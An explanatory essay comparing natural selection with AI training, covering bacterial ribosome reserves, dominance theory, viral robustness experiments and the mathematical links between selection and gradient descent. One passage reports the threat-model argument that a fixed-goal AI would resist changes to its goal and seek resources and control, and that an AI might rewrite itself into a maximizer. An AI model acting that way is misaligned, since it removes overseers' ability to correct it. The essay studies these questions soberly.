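# Natural Selection and AI Training: What the Robustness of Organisms Can and Cannot Show About AI Systems

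## What is being inferred from organisms to AI systems?

Biological robustness is the ability of an organism to keep working when its genes mutate, when part of it fails or when its surroundings change. It usually has a drawback. For example, a bacterium that carries proteins for using a food it may never encounter grows more slowly on the food it has. Some writers on AI argue that because evolution produced no animal that directs everything it does toward one fixed goal, the processes that produce AI systems probably won't produce a system that does so either. Whether this inference holds depends on how selection produces robust organisms and whether AI training works in the same way.

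### Natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. Individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents who leave more descendants tend to have offspring who do so too. In Darwin's own example, long-legged wolves catch more prey and raise more cubs, the cubs inherit the long legs, and the trait spreads over many generations. Mutations, which are random changes to the genes, supply new differences for selection to work on.

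Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a type of organism in its environment. If it meant the number of offspring an organism actually left, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records as an old complaint against the theory. The actual number also depends on luck, since lightning can kill the fastest wolf. Genetic drift is change in a population's make-up due to chance, and it is stronger in smaller populations.

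The arithmetic of selection is short. Suppose type A makes up a fraction p of a population and type B the rest, with fitnesses wA and wB. Leaving out mutation and drift, A's share in the next generation is

p′ = p·wA / (p·wA + (1 − p)·wB)

If variant A leaves 10% more offspring than variant B, the ratio of A to B grows by 10% each generation, and A goes from 1% of the population to half of it in about 48 generations. This calculation does not include conditions that the population has not met.

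### AI training

A neural network is a very large formula whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers, its weights. The biggest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training starts from random weights and changes them so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on its training data. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a computer takes a small random batch of data, works out the gradient on it, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

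new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

Then it takes another batch and does the same again, a great many times.

Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. In RL, the model produces outputs, such as several attempts at a math problem, and a checker gives each one a score called the reward. Training then updates the model to make outputs with higher rewards more likely.

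Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare natural selection with gradient descent in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that both processes blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior. But they warn against loose biological analogies, because selection changes a genome that then has to build a brain, while gradient descent changes every parameter of the network directly.

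### Spare ribosomes in bacteria

A hedged design gives up some performance in the usual conditions to do acceptably in others or after damage, whereas a narrowly optimized design does best under one set of conditions and much worse outside them. Biologists can measure this tradeoff in bacteria.

A cell grows by using its ribosomes to make protein. It needs fewer ribosomes when nutrients are poor, yet the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* keeps a surplus of ribosomal protein equal to about 7% of all its protein. During slow growth, as many as 80% of its ribosomes are idle. Mori, Schink and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the benefit of a proteome reserve in fluctuating environments*, calculated how this surplus harms and benefits the cell.

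The researchers grew *E. coli* on aspartate, a poor food on which the cells doubled about every half day (a growth rate of 0.06 per hour). When they moved the cells to rich broth, the growth rate jumped at once to about 0.52 per hour, then climbed more slowly toward 2.45 per hour, a doubling every 17 minutes, as the cells built more ribosomes. The early jump came from idle ribosomes that began making protein as soon as raw material arrived. Across ten such shifts from different starting foods, cells with more ribosomal protein beforehand had larger initial jumps in growth rate, in reasonable agreement with the model's predictions from steady-state measurements alone.

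The price shows up in steady growth. Ribosomal protein can fill at most about 48% of the cell's protein, and the reserve comes out of that share:

top growth rate = ν × (48% − reserve)

Here ν is the rate at which a unit of ribosomal protein can make new protein, roughly 6 per hour. The formula gives 2.9 per hour with no reserve and about 2.5 with a 7% reserve, which is close to the 2.45 that Mori and colleagues measured. The reserve therefore lowers the cell's top speed by about 15%.

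Which design does better depends on how long the rich food lasts. Mori and colleagues calculated the growth of strains with reserves of 2%, 7% and 15%. The strain with 15% leads at first but falls behind after about an hour and a half. The strain with 2% does poorly in any feast shorter than three hours. For feasts longer than about an hour, the best reserve satisfies ν × reserve ≈ 1/T, where T is the length of the feast, so the best reserve approaches zero as feasts get longer. By this rule, the bacterium's actual 7% is best for feasts of two to three hours, which is about how long rich food lasts in the human gut after a meal.

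The growth jumps were measured, the contest between strains was calculated, and the match with the gut is only suggestive. *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs* (2024) reports a similar reserve in yeast and describes it as an advantage when conditions fluctuate, but attributes it to leaky expression of the genes for ribosomal RNA. The reserve could therefore have begun as a by-product.

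Idle ribosomes are only part of the unused protein in *E. coli*. Balakrishnan and Cremer (2023) report in *Conditionally unutilized proteins and their profound effects on growth and adaptation* that up to half of the protein in steadily growing cells has no use in their current conditions. When acetate is the only food, transporters for absent foods make up about 11% of the protein. Swimming machinery makes up another 14%, although the cells don't need to swim to reach food because a machine shakes the flask. Deleting the swimming genes makes the cells grow faster.

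Evolution can also remove abilities. When *E. coli* evolves under constant, well-mixed laboratory conditions, it loses the ability to swim and to live on foods the experimenters left out. These populations had variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction like any others, but their surroundings did not change, and they evolved toward narrow designs.

Spare protein that helps cells adapt to one change can slow their adaptation to another. When glucose runs out and only acetate is left, *E. coli* stops growing for a while, and Balakrishnan and Cremer attribute much of the delay to cells making proteins they do not need on acetate. Growth resumes sooner in strains that cannot make the proteins used for swimming.

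### Three meanings of "robust"

The word covers properties that need separate evidence.

*Mutational robustness* is how little random changes to an organism's genes, or to a network's weights, affect its performance. Some of an organism's robustness comes from the genetic code. For example, four three-letter DNA sequences encode the amino acid glycine and differ only in the last letter, so a mutation that replaces that letter doesn't change the protein. To test a network's robustness, researchers can add random noise to its weights and measure the loss again.

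*Environmental robustness* is how little performance changes when outside conditions change. For example, every cell carries the ribosome reserve, which lets it speed up sooner when the food improves.

*Bet-hedging* means accepting lower average reproductive success in return for less variation between generations. A lineage often does this by producing several kinds of individual, none of them robust alone. *Non-genetic variability* (Levien, Min and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic case. In the 1940s J. W. Bigger treated bacteria with penicillin and found that about one cell in a million survived. Later researchers tracked single *E. coli* cells and found that such survivors, called persisters, had entered their slow-growing state by chance before the drug arrived. A population without persisters usually grows faster but fares worse once an antibiotic is added. Similarly, some desert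 wildflower seeds stay dormant in the ground until a later year. Whether bet-hedging benefits a lineage in the long run depends on how growth multiplies over the generations.

An organism can have one of these properties and lack the others. A bacterial population can survive penicillin even though the drug kills its ordinary cells, because it also contains persisters, which barely grow. Spare ribosomes help a cell adjust faster to a change of diet but give it no general protection against a broken gene. The distinction matters even more in AI, because a network could tolerate a lot of noise in its weights and still pursue a single goal in every situation. Adding noise to the weights shows whether the network's behavior persists, whatever that behavior is.

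### The inference and its weak points

A coherent maximizer is an agent whose choices all maximize the expected value of one consistent utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that works in the situations that trigger it.

1. Natural selection made organisms hedged designs, which get by on many heuristics.
2. AI systems are also products of selection.
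3. Therefore capable AI systems will be hedged collections of heuristics and not coherent maximizers.

In *Contra strong coherence*, DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that no human or other animal behaves as if it had one unchangeable goal. Mammals came to value play and friendship for their own sake, though these drives spread because they helped with survival and reproduction. DragonGod expects deep learning to give similar results, but labels the post low-confidence speculation. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, asks why we should expect natural selection or gradient descent to create a fixed goal, given that humans outstripped the other apes without one steering all their abilities.

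The premise about organisms is too broad as it stands. Selection made *E. coli* hedged in the gut and narrower in the flask.

Writers who describe AI systems as products of selection disagree about what selection is. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) treats natural selection, machine-learning training and economic profitability as outer processes that determine which kinds of agent arise. *Understanding Selection Theorems* adds the researcher who keeps some designs and discards others. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) locates selection inside a single training run, where gradient descent strengthens useful patterns among the random starting weights. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) instead likens unequal reproduction to choosing among candidate models based on evaluations. These are different processes, and what is true of one may not be true of the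 others. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich doubt the comparison with natural selection itself, arguing that the more that intelligent agents direct an evolutionary process from above, the less Darwinian it becomes.

Hedging is also compatible with maximizing. Mori and colleagues derived a 7% reserve by maximizing total growth over the whole feast, even though the reserve looks wasteful at any given moment. An agent with one fixed goal and an uncertain future would keep reserves too. Evidence that selection favors hedged bodies or behavior is therefore too weak to support the inference about goals.

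Readers of DragonGod's post raised a different objection, that AI systems, unlike animals, may be able to rewrite their own minds. An AI that finds itself to be a jumble of heuristics might turn itself into something closer to a maximizer, or build one. DragonGod answered that an agent with changeable values would not want to become a maximizer, and that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated one directly. Even if the critics are right, the inference from organisms could still hold for the systems that training produces, though it would be less informative about what those systems later become or build.

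This matters a great deal to people who worry about single-minded AI, because an agent with a fixed goal has reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, and nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and control. Nostalgebraist thinks such agents are inevitably hard to align, or get to act as people intend, whereas an AI with goals as fluid as a person's might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion. Nostalgebraist does not call that outcome safe, since humans could still lose their place as the dominant species.

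Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) went further and proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He supported this with a survey. According to a summary by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, experts ranked animals, humans, organizations and machine-learning models by intelligence and, independently, by coherence, and the smarter entities were ranked as less coherent. These rankings are impressions. Anthropic's researchers later tested the idea on AI models, defining incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that, under this definition, a model that rarely errs can count as highly incoherent, while a rock counts as extremely coherent. The objection seems right, at least about goals, because a model can make scattered mistakes while pursuing a single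 aim.

### When a biological result carries over

Counting the similarities between evolution and training will not settle whether a conclusion about organisms also holds for AI systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same color as", said of swans, has the same logical form as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same color flock together, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to be found in groups. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse required that causes link the known features to the inferred one, and that the two cases have no known difference in the essential features and causes.

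Quintin Pope applied a standard of this kind to AI in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden leap in AI capability, and those who predict it often cite the human leap past other animals. Pope attributes the human leap to the removal of a bottleneck: for most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, but culture then let humans pass some of it on, and progress sped up enormously. He argues that AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, so the human leap is no reason to expect a similar leap in AI.

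Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected that such a standard would rule out most arguments that reason from comparable cases. Pope replied that comparisons are fine where the causes play similar roles. He makes one himself, arguing that because brains learn from far less data than GPT-4 needed, designs that need less data must exist.

A biological result about robustness carries over to AI only if the feature of selection that caused it is also present in training, or if something else in training has the same effect. For instance, training has no genetic mutation, but random noise in the batches might push networks toward the kind of design that mutation favors in organisms. If training has neither, the biological result gives no reason to expect either hedged AI or maximizers.

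In the model of Mori and colleagues, the ribosome reserve is useful because rich food comes and goes, and cells benefit from growing quickly as soon as it arrives. The laboratory populations show that variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction are not enough to maintain a stock of idle protein. The reserve is therefore evidence about AI only to the extent that training changes the conditions a model faces and penalizes it for adjusting slowly. A training run that scored a model under one steady set of conditions would resemble the laboratory flask, and by the same reasoning it should favor a narrow design.

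## Was the robustness of organisms selected for, or is it a by-product?

The inference from organisms to AI assumes that natural selection favored robust designs. Organisms do tolerate a lot of damage. When biologists disable the genes of baker's yeast one at a time, up to half of the losses hardly affect how well the cells do in the laboratory. Spare copies explain part of this, but at least 40% of the genes that yeast can lose with little effect have no duplicate. Some of those genes may matter more in the wild, where conditions are harsher. Even so, selection may not have favored this tolerance for its own sake. It could be a by-product of something else that selection favored, or of the way cells work.

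### Three explanations

The standard classification comes from de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues (2003), in *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness*, who concentrate on robustness to mutation.

Robustness is *adaptive* if selection favored it for its own sake. Most mutations to a well-adapted organism are harmful, so a gene that reduces their effects should give its carriers more surviving offspring.

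Robustness to mutation is *congruent* if it is a side effect of selection for coping with changed conditions. Heat-shock proteins, for example, help other proteins fold into working shapes, which matters most when a cell overheats. They also limit the damage when mutations make proteins fold badly. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment on *E. coli* that had accumulated harmful mutations for 3,240 generations and lost almost half their fitness. Making the cells produce extra GroEL, a heat-shock protein, restored much of that fitness, but only in rich food, so the protection seems to have a drawback. Changed conditions also affect traits more than mutation does. In one generation, new mutations usually add between a thousandth and a hundredth as much variation to a trait as the environment causes.

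Robustness is *intrinsic* if it comes with a working system whether or not selection favors it. In simulations of the gene networks that lay out a fruit fly's body segments, the simplest networks that worked were also robust. Later simulations suggested that less robust networks could have come first, in which case selection could have increased their robustness.

De Visser and colleagues compare the three kinds of robustness using a landscape in which every possible set of genes is a point and the sets that work well form a high plateau. A mutation is a step in a random direction. If the whole plateau is broad, any population that reaches it will be robust, and that robustness is intrinsic. If much of the plateau consists of narrow ledges, a population will probably arrive on a ledge and be fragile. It becomes robust only if selection then moves it to a broader part, a flat optimum where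 small changes reduce performance very little, and that robustness is adaptive. Robustness is congruent when it follows from surviving changes in conditions. Such changes make sets of genes near the plateau's edges stop working well, so a population that survives them is well inside the plateau and can absorb more mutations too.

### The dispute over dominance

Geneticists have argued about these explanations longest in the case of dominance. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. When one copy is broken, the animal often looks and functions as if both worked. Geneticists then call the working copy dominant and the broken one recessive.

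Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, proposed in 1928 that selection makes harmful mutations recessive, and he returned to the idea in *The Evolution of Dominance* (1931). He supposed that when a harmful mutation first appears, an animal with one broken copy of the gene is halfway between a normal animal and one with two broken copies. The same mutation keeps recurring, and animals with one broken copy are far more common than animals with two. Selection would therefore favor variants of other genes, called modifiers, that bring these carriers closer to normal, until the broken copy eventually became recessive.

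The difficulty is that a modifier helps so few animals. Suppose a working copy breaks with probability u per generation, and having one broken copy lowers fitness by a fraction c. New breakages add u to the share of broken copies each generation, while selection removes about c times that share, so the share settles at u/c. Each animal has two copies, so about 2u/c of the animals carry a broken one, and each carrier loses c:

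average fitness loss = (2u/c) × c = 2u

The severity c cancels out because worse mutations do more harm to each carrier, but selection keeps them rarer. Even a modifier that protected carriers perfectly could therefore gain an advantage of only about 2u, twice the mutation rate. If a gene breaks once in a million copies, the advantage is two parts in a million. The modifier would then need about 2.3 million generations to grow from 1% of the population to half, compared with 48 generations for a variant with a 10% advantage.

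Fisher called the process "extremely slow", as Hussain recounts in *A dominance-assimilated liability model for complex fitness traits*. Sewall Wright, another founder of the field, agreed about the size of the benefit but thought it ruled the theory out, because a modifier gene has other functions in the body. If changing the gene reduced fitness by even one part in ten thousand through one of those functions, the harm would be fifty times the benefit. De Visser and colleagues add that selection this weak has no effect unless the population is larger than about 1/U, where U is the mutation rate of whatever the modifier protects. If it protects a single gene that mutates once in a million copies, the population must be larger than about a million. Adaptive robustness is more plausible when one mechanism protects many genes, as heat-shock proteins do, because the small benefits add up.

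Wright thought that dominance came from the chemistry of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Adding more of an enzyme raises output a lot at first and then less and less, as other things begin to limit the rate. A cell that normally makes plenty of an enzyme therefore loses little output when the amount falls by half. In 1981 Henrik Kacser and James Burns extended this idea from single enzymes to chains of them.

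In the simplest version of their model, each enzyme in a chain turns the previous one's product into the next substance. Each step resists the flow, less so when its enzyme is more active, and the resistances add up like those of electrical resistors joined end to end:

flow = k / (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + … + 1/eₙ)

Here e₁ to eₙ are the activities of the n enzymes and k is a constant. Take ten enzymes, each with activity 1. The total resistance is 10. If one enzyme's activity falls by half, its resistance doubles and the total becomes 11, so the flow drops to 10/11 of normal, or about 91%. If the enzyme disappears, the flow stops. An animal with one broken copy of the enzyme's gene thus loses about 9% of the flow and an animal with two loses all of it, although the calculation doesn't assume any selection for tolerance. In a chain of 50 enzymes, one broken copy would reduce the flow by only about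 2%.

This protection depends on the resistance being spread across many steps. If a single enzyme accounts for half the resistance, halving the amount of that enzyme cuts the flow by a third. Some feedback loops can also make the flow much more sensitive to changes in an enzyme. De Visser and colleagues cite several critics who deny that dominance is inevitable. Selection may have helped to shape the pathways that have this protection.

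Fisher's account predicts that mild mutations are about as recessive as severe ones, because severity cancels out of his calculation, whereas the enzyme account predicts that they are less recessive. A mutation that removes 10% of an enzyme's activity reduces the ten-step chain's flow by about 1.1% when both copies of the gene have it, and by 0.5%, or about half as much, when only one does. For a mutation that destroys the enzyme, the reductions are 100% and 9%. Brian Charlesworth pointed out in 1979 that fruit flies fit the enzyme account, since the mutations that most reduced the flies' survival to adulthood were also the most recessive. The University of British Columbia's *The Debate over Dominance* lists this as evidence for Wright.

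J. B. S. Haldane proposed that organisms make more enzyme than they usually need, as a margin of safety. De Visser and colleagues treat this as a congruent explanation, in which the margin evolved for unusual conditions and also happens to compensate for a broken copy of a gene. Hussain describes a 1939 version in which the margin evolved to protect against broken copies. *Gene expression drives the evolution of dominance* (2018) attributes both benefits to the extra enzyme. Whether the margin evolved for unusual conditions or for broken copies matters for the best-known experiment in the dispute.

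### Orr's test

In 1991 H. Allen Orr tested these theories with *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a single-celled green alga that normally has one copy of each gene. It has two copies only briefly, during reproduction, and does not grow in that state. Selection has therefore had almost no chance to favor modifiers that protect cells with one working and one broken copy of a gene. But biologists can keep the alga growing with two copies in the laboratory.

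Orr gathered data on mutations in these artificial two-copy cells. If dominance had to evolve as Fisher described, most mutations should have had halfway effects. Most were completely recessive, and only about 10% had effects in between. The alga has no flagella, the whip-like tails it swims with, during its natural two-copy phase, so selection could not have protected the genes for them in that phase. Yet mutations in these genes were recessive too.

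Hussain objects that Orr assumed, but did not show, that two-copy cells need more of each gene's product than one-copy cells do. If they need no more, one working copy is enough and the mutations were bound to look recessive. The artificial cells are about twice as large as normal ones, which suggests that they need more of some products, but size alone doesn't show how much of each they need.

The objection weakens the case for Wright's chemical explanation more than the case against Fisher. If one working copy is enough for a two-copy cell, the cell still tolerates a broken gene without having been selected to do so. Fisher's process could have operated in animals, which carry two copies throughout life, but Orr's result indicates that dominance can arise without it. Hussain wants to revive Fisher's theory by placing the modifier in the gene's own promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls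 how much product the cell makes. Such a modifier would have few other functions, which answers Wright's point about side effects, but the mutation rate would still limit its benefit.

Orr's result is also compatible with one form of Haldane's theory, because an alga with a single copy of each gene can benefit from spare enzyme in bad conditions just as a fly can. The test therefore counts against selection for protection from broken copies, but it does not distinguish intrinsic robustness from congruent robustness. It also does not cover every gene. Wright's account works better for enzymes than for other proteins, and biologists think Fisher's mechanism may operate in a few special cases, such as harmless animals that mimic dangerous ones.

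### Experiments on viruses and proteins

Adaptive robustness should be easier to find where mutations are frequent, so RNA viruses, which copy their genes with many errors, are good candidates. Even in these viruses, it is hard to demonstrate, according to *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* (2010). The population should first have finished adapting, which is difficult to prove, and robustness brings no benefit until mutated offspring appear. The successful experiments either made robustness less important and checked whether it declined, or raised the mutation rate and checked whether the more robust population outcompeted the less robust one.

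In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) raised the mutation rate in two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus that had each spent about 100 generations in the same kind of hamster cells. Population A came from a genome assembled in the laboratory, and population B came from a natural sample with a long laboratory history. To measure robustness, they started 24 lines from each population and repeatedly restarted each line from a single virus, so that harmful mutations built up with little selection to remove them. The average harmful mutation cut fitness by about 44% in A and 6% in B.

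The researchers then let the two populations compete. A won under ordinary conditions, but B did better as they added more 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations, and won above about 30 micrograms per milliliter. A different mutagen also helped B relative to A. B still carried more mutations than A after treatment, so it had not simply kept the drug out of its genes.

In this experiment, a slower, more robust virus beat a faster one because mutations had become frequent. But B was already more robust before the drug was added, and Sanjuán and colleagues leave open whether frequent mutation could turn a fragile virus into a robust one. They cite a similar result in viroids, tiny infectious RNA molecules that live in plants, where a slow but highly variable kind gained on a faster one under ultraviolet light. Simulated organisms that evolved at high mutation rates also settled on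 lower, flatter fitness peaks.

*Evolution of Mutational Robustness in an RNA Virus* (Montville, Froissart and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that made robustness less important for some populations of φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. When several viruses enter one cell, a damaged virus can use proteins that the intact ones make, so its mutations do less harm. The researchers used six populations that had evolved for 300 generations. In three of them, viruses nearly always infected cells alone, while in the other three, about 97% of infected cells held more than one virus at every fifth generation. The researchers took ten viruses from each population to start new lines, then restarted each line from a single virus every day for 20 days, long enough for about one new mutation to become established in each.

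The lines from viruses that had infected cells alone changed less in fitness, and differed less from one another, than the lines from viruses that had shared cells. This is expected if selection maintains robustness in viruses that depend on their own genes. But Montville and colleagues did not put the common ancestor through the same procedure, and they think it more likely that the sharing viruses lost robustness than that the solitary ones gained it.

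A protein experiment isolates the effect of selection more cleanly. Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, evolved the enzyme cytochrome P450. In each generation they introduced an average of 1.4 random changes into the gene. A variant passed if it had at least 75% of the starting enzyme's activity, and higher activity brought no further advantage. In one population, the researchers tested 435 variants per generation, and all those that passed contributed equally to the next. In 22 separate lines, they tested one variant at a time, and it replaced its parent only if it passed.

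A fragile protein in the large population leaves fewer working descendants than its sturdier relatives, which gradually take over. A line with only one sequence has no such relatives, so a fragile protein stays until a working variant replaces it. At the end, 50% of new variants from the large population still worked, compared with 39% from the single-sequence lines. The proteins from the large population also withstood more heat.

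However, 48% of new variants had worked at the start, so the large population had gained almost nothing, and most of the gap came from decline in the single lines. The starting protein came from a population of 174 variants per generation, so it may already have been more robust than the protein in a typical single line. The result is better evidence that selection can maintain robustness than that it can create it. The experiment also had only one large population. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the same process operates in many viruses and some bacteria, but probably not in humans and other multicellular organisms, whose populations produce too few mutations per protein in each generation.

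A long experiment on bacteria found no increase in robustness. Santiago Elena and Richard Lenski took *E. coli* that had adapted to a simple laboratory environment for 10,000 generations and compared them with their ancestor. They gave both strains the same 12 random insertions of DNA, and the insertions did as much harm in the evolved strain as in the ancestor. De Visser and colleagues suggest that the mutation rate was too low, that the experiment was too short, or that the bacteria had become robust only to the kinds of mutation that occur naturally in them. They also expect little adaptive robustness to build up while a population is still improving, because a mechanism that reduces the effects of harmful mutations can also reduce the effects of helpful ones.

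Selection can thus favor robustness to mutation when mutations are frequent and populations are large. Viruses meet these conditions much better than mammals do, but DragonGod and others who draw lessons for AI are mostly thinking of mammals.

### Survivorship

Robust organisms could also be common because fragile ones have disappeared. Biologists study organisms from lineages that lasted, and those may be a poor sample of what evolution produced.

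Suppose that evolution produces 10 robust lineages and 90 narrow ones, and that each major change of climate or food supply wipes out a tenth of the robust lineages and half of the narrow ones. After ten such changes, about 3.5 robust lineages and fewer than 0.1 narrow ones remain on average. A biologist arriving then would find almost only robust organisms, even though most lineages started out narrow. These numbers are invented, but the effect appears whenever robust lineages last longer. It is a kind of selection, but it acts on whole lineages over long periods and need not make any one population more robust.

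There is little direct evidence for this effect. *Thermostable ancestors enabled evolutionary diversification of promiscuous chemical defence enzymes* (2026) compares reconstructed ancestors of a family of P450 enzymes. The ancestor of one branch, CYP2C, withstood temperatures 13.5 to 22 °C higher than the ancestors of other branches, and its branch has produced roughly four times as many working forms. Its extra stability may have let it tolerate useful mutations that made the protein less stable, but this explanation is tentative and rests on one lineage. A follow-up to the φ6 experiment, *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (2008), supports the idea that robustness can help a population adapt to a new danger, in this case heat.

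Survivorship also makes the other explanations harder to test. To show that a trait has become more robust, a biologist must compare it with the earlier version, which usually no longer exists outside the laboratory. The narrow *E. coli* that evolve in flasks are an exception to the usual sampling. They survive only because experimenters keep supplying the conditions that suit them.

### Systems made in another way

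If robustness is adaptive, another process will produce it only if that process keeps disturbing its designs at random and favors those that still work. The single lines of P450 underwent random changes and had to meet a minimum standard of function, but they still became more fragile because nothing replaced a fragile protein as long as it worked. A process that stops while performance is still rising may also stop too early for robustness to build up.

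A system that has to work in many conditions while it takes shape could also come to tolerate internal damage, if the same mechanism deals with both. This is called congruent robustness. Heat-shock proteins, for example, help cells tolerate both heat and mutations, because both make proteins misfold. To extend the argument to a neural network, researchers would have to show that unfamiliar inputs and altered weights cause similar failures.

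Intrinsic robustness carries over to AI systems most easily, because it does not depend on how the system came about. A pathway of ten enzymes that share the resistance equally will keep 91% of its flow after one enzyme's activity is halved, whether the pathway evolved or a chemist assembled it. An artificial network that spreads its work over many parts in a similar way should tolerate damage too. But the evidence for this is the network's structure, which researchers can examine by damaging the network, so the argument does not need natural selection.

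Survivorship gives the least reason to expect a new system to be robust, because a newly trained model has not outlasted any rivals. If companies kept withdrawing models that failed when conditions changed, the models still in use after many years might be as robust as today's organisms, but the next model they trained might not be.

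## Is gradient descent the same process as natural selection?

If gradient descent were natural selection in another form, results about organisms would apply to AI training without a feature-by-feature comparison. Researchers have written both processes as the same equation and proved that mutation and selection become gradient descent under certain conditions. But those conditions exclude much of what makes selection favor robustness.

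Both processes reach complicated designs by building on small improvements. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, uses a lock with 23 letter wheels to show how much this helps. Someone who spins every wheel once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit a chosen phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the phrase appears in about ten minutes. The method works on a single lock, so it needs no population or reproduction, and Arthur counts neural networks among the systems that can adapt this way. Building on small improvements explains how both processes find designs that pure luck never would, but not whether those designs are hedged or narrow.

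### Lande's equation

Biologists often describe a population by the averages of its traits, such as leg length. In the 1970s Russell Lande gave an equation for how selection changes these averages in one generation:

change in average traits = G × gradient of ln(mean fitness)

G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. It records how much each trait varies for inherited reasons and which traits tend to vary together. The gradient gives how fast the logarithm of the population's mean fitness would rise if each average went up slightly. The SGD update has the same form:

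change in weights = −(step size) × gradient of loss

The signs differ because training lowers the loss while selection raises fitness. A larger difference is that SGD multiplies the whole gradient by one number, whereas G can change the direction of the step. Suppose longer legs raise a wolf's fitness and body weight does not affect it, so the gradient is 0.1 for legs and 0 for weight. If leg length has a genetic variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with weight, average leg length rises by 0.2 and average weight by 0.1. The wolves get heavier because the genes for long legs tend to come with genes for heavy bodies. A trait with no genetic variation does not respond to selection, however useful a change would be.

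Genetic variance also acts like a step size in that too much of it can drive a population away from a fitness peak. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, considers a single trait with genetic variance p near a peak of curvature a. If the population's average trait value is x away from the peak, the next generation's average is (1 − pa)x away. When pa is 0.5, half the distance remains. When pa is 1.7, the population overshoots the peak each generation but still closes in on it. When pa is 2.2, each generation's average is farther from the peak than the last. Training runs diverge for the same reason when engineers set the step size too high. Ridenhour proves that a population stays near a peak if its genetic variance in every direction is less than 2 divided by the steepest local curvature.

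Over longer periods, selection resembles Newton's method, which is more sophisticated than SGD because it divides the gradient by the curvature. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, show that selection uses up variation fastest in the directions where fitness curves most sharply. The population then takes short steps in those directions and long steps in flatter ones.

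### Frank's law

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, fits natural selection, SGD, Newton's method and most other learning methods into a single equation:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

*Force* is the push toward better performance. In SGD it is the gradient, and in a population it is the slope of a line fitted to a plot of fitness against the trait.

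The *metric* turns that push into a movement. For natural selection it is the table of variances and covariances, for Newton's method it is one divided by the curvature, and for SGD it is just the step size.

*Bias* covers changes that do not come from the current force. One example is momentum, which many optimizers use to keep the weights moving in the direction of earlier steps. In a population, mutations that tend to push a trait in one direction would count as bias.

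*Noise* is random movement that averages to zero. It comes from the choice of batches in SGD and from genetic drift in a population.

Frank derives the law from the Price equation, which splits any change in an average into a part due to some types becoming more common and a part due to the types themselves changing. Suppose half a population has trait value 1 and half has 3, with relative fitnesses of 0.9 and 1.1. The next generation is 45% ones and 55% threes, so the average rises from 2 to 2.1. The trait's variance (the metric) is 1, and fitness rises by 0.1 per unit of trait (the force), so metric times force equals the 0.1 increase in the average.

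The two answers must agree, because the Price equation only rearranges the definition of an average. Frank accepts this and calls the law a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis. The law would therefore hold whether a population evolved a hedged design or a narrow one. To predict which, a researcher has to know what goes into the four terms.

### Mutating a network's weights

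A stronger result concerns a process that never calculates a gradient. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, consider one network and repeat three steps:

1. Add a small random number to every weight.
2. Measure the loss again.
3. Keep the change if the loss fell. If the loss rose, keep the change with a probability that shrinks as the rise gets larger, and otherwise undo it.

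"Correspondence between Neuroevolution and Gradient Descent" proves that when a network is trained by random mutation and selection, and the mutations are very small, its weights move as they would under gradient descent with random noise added. If many copies of the process start from the same weights, their average follows plain gradient descent. This is because a tiny mutation changes the loss only through the part of it that lies along the gradient, while the sideways parts are equally likely to go either way and cancel in the average. The proof applies to any network architecture, and simulations of small networks agreed with it.

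In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) reached a similar result from a standard model in population genetics. Their algorithm tries many random changes of limited size, tests each one separately on the same batch of data, and keeps the best. As the number of tries grows without limit, the best change approaches the step that SGD would take on that batch. The proof assumes a locally smooth loss surface, a nonzero gradient and very small steps. The biological model behind it also assumes strong selection, organisms with one copy of each gene, and mutations so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives.

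The assumption of rare mutations matters a great deal for robustness. The P450 enzyme lost some of its robustness in lines with one variant at a time, but not in a large population. Kucharavy and colleagues' theorem describes a population much like those single lines, and Whitelam and colleagues' proof uses a single network. Both results therefore match gradient descent to a kind of evolution in which a robust design has little advantage over a fragile one.

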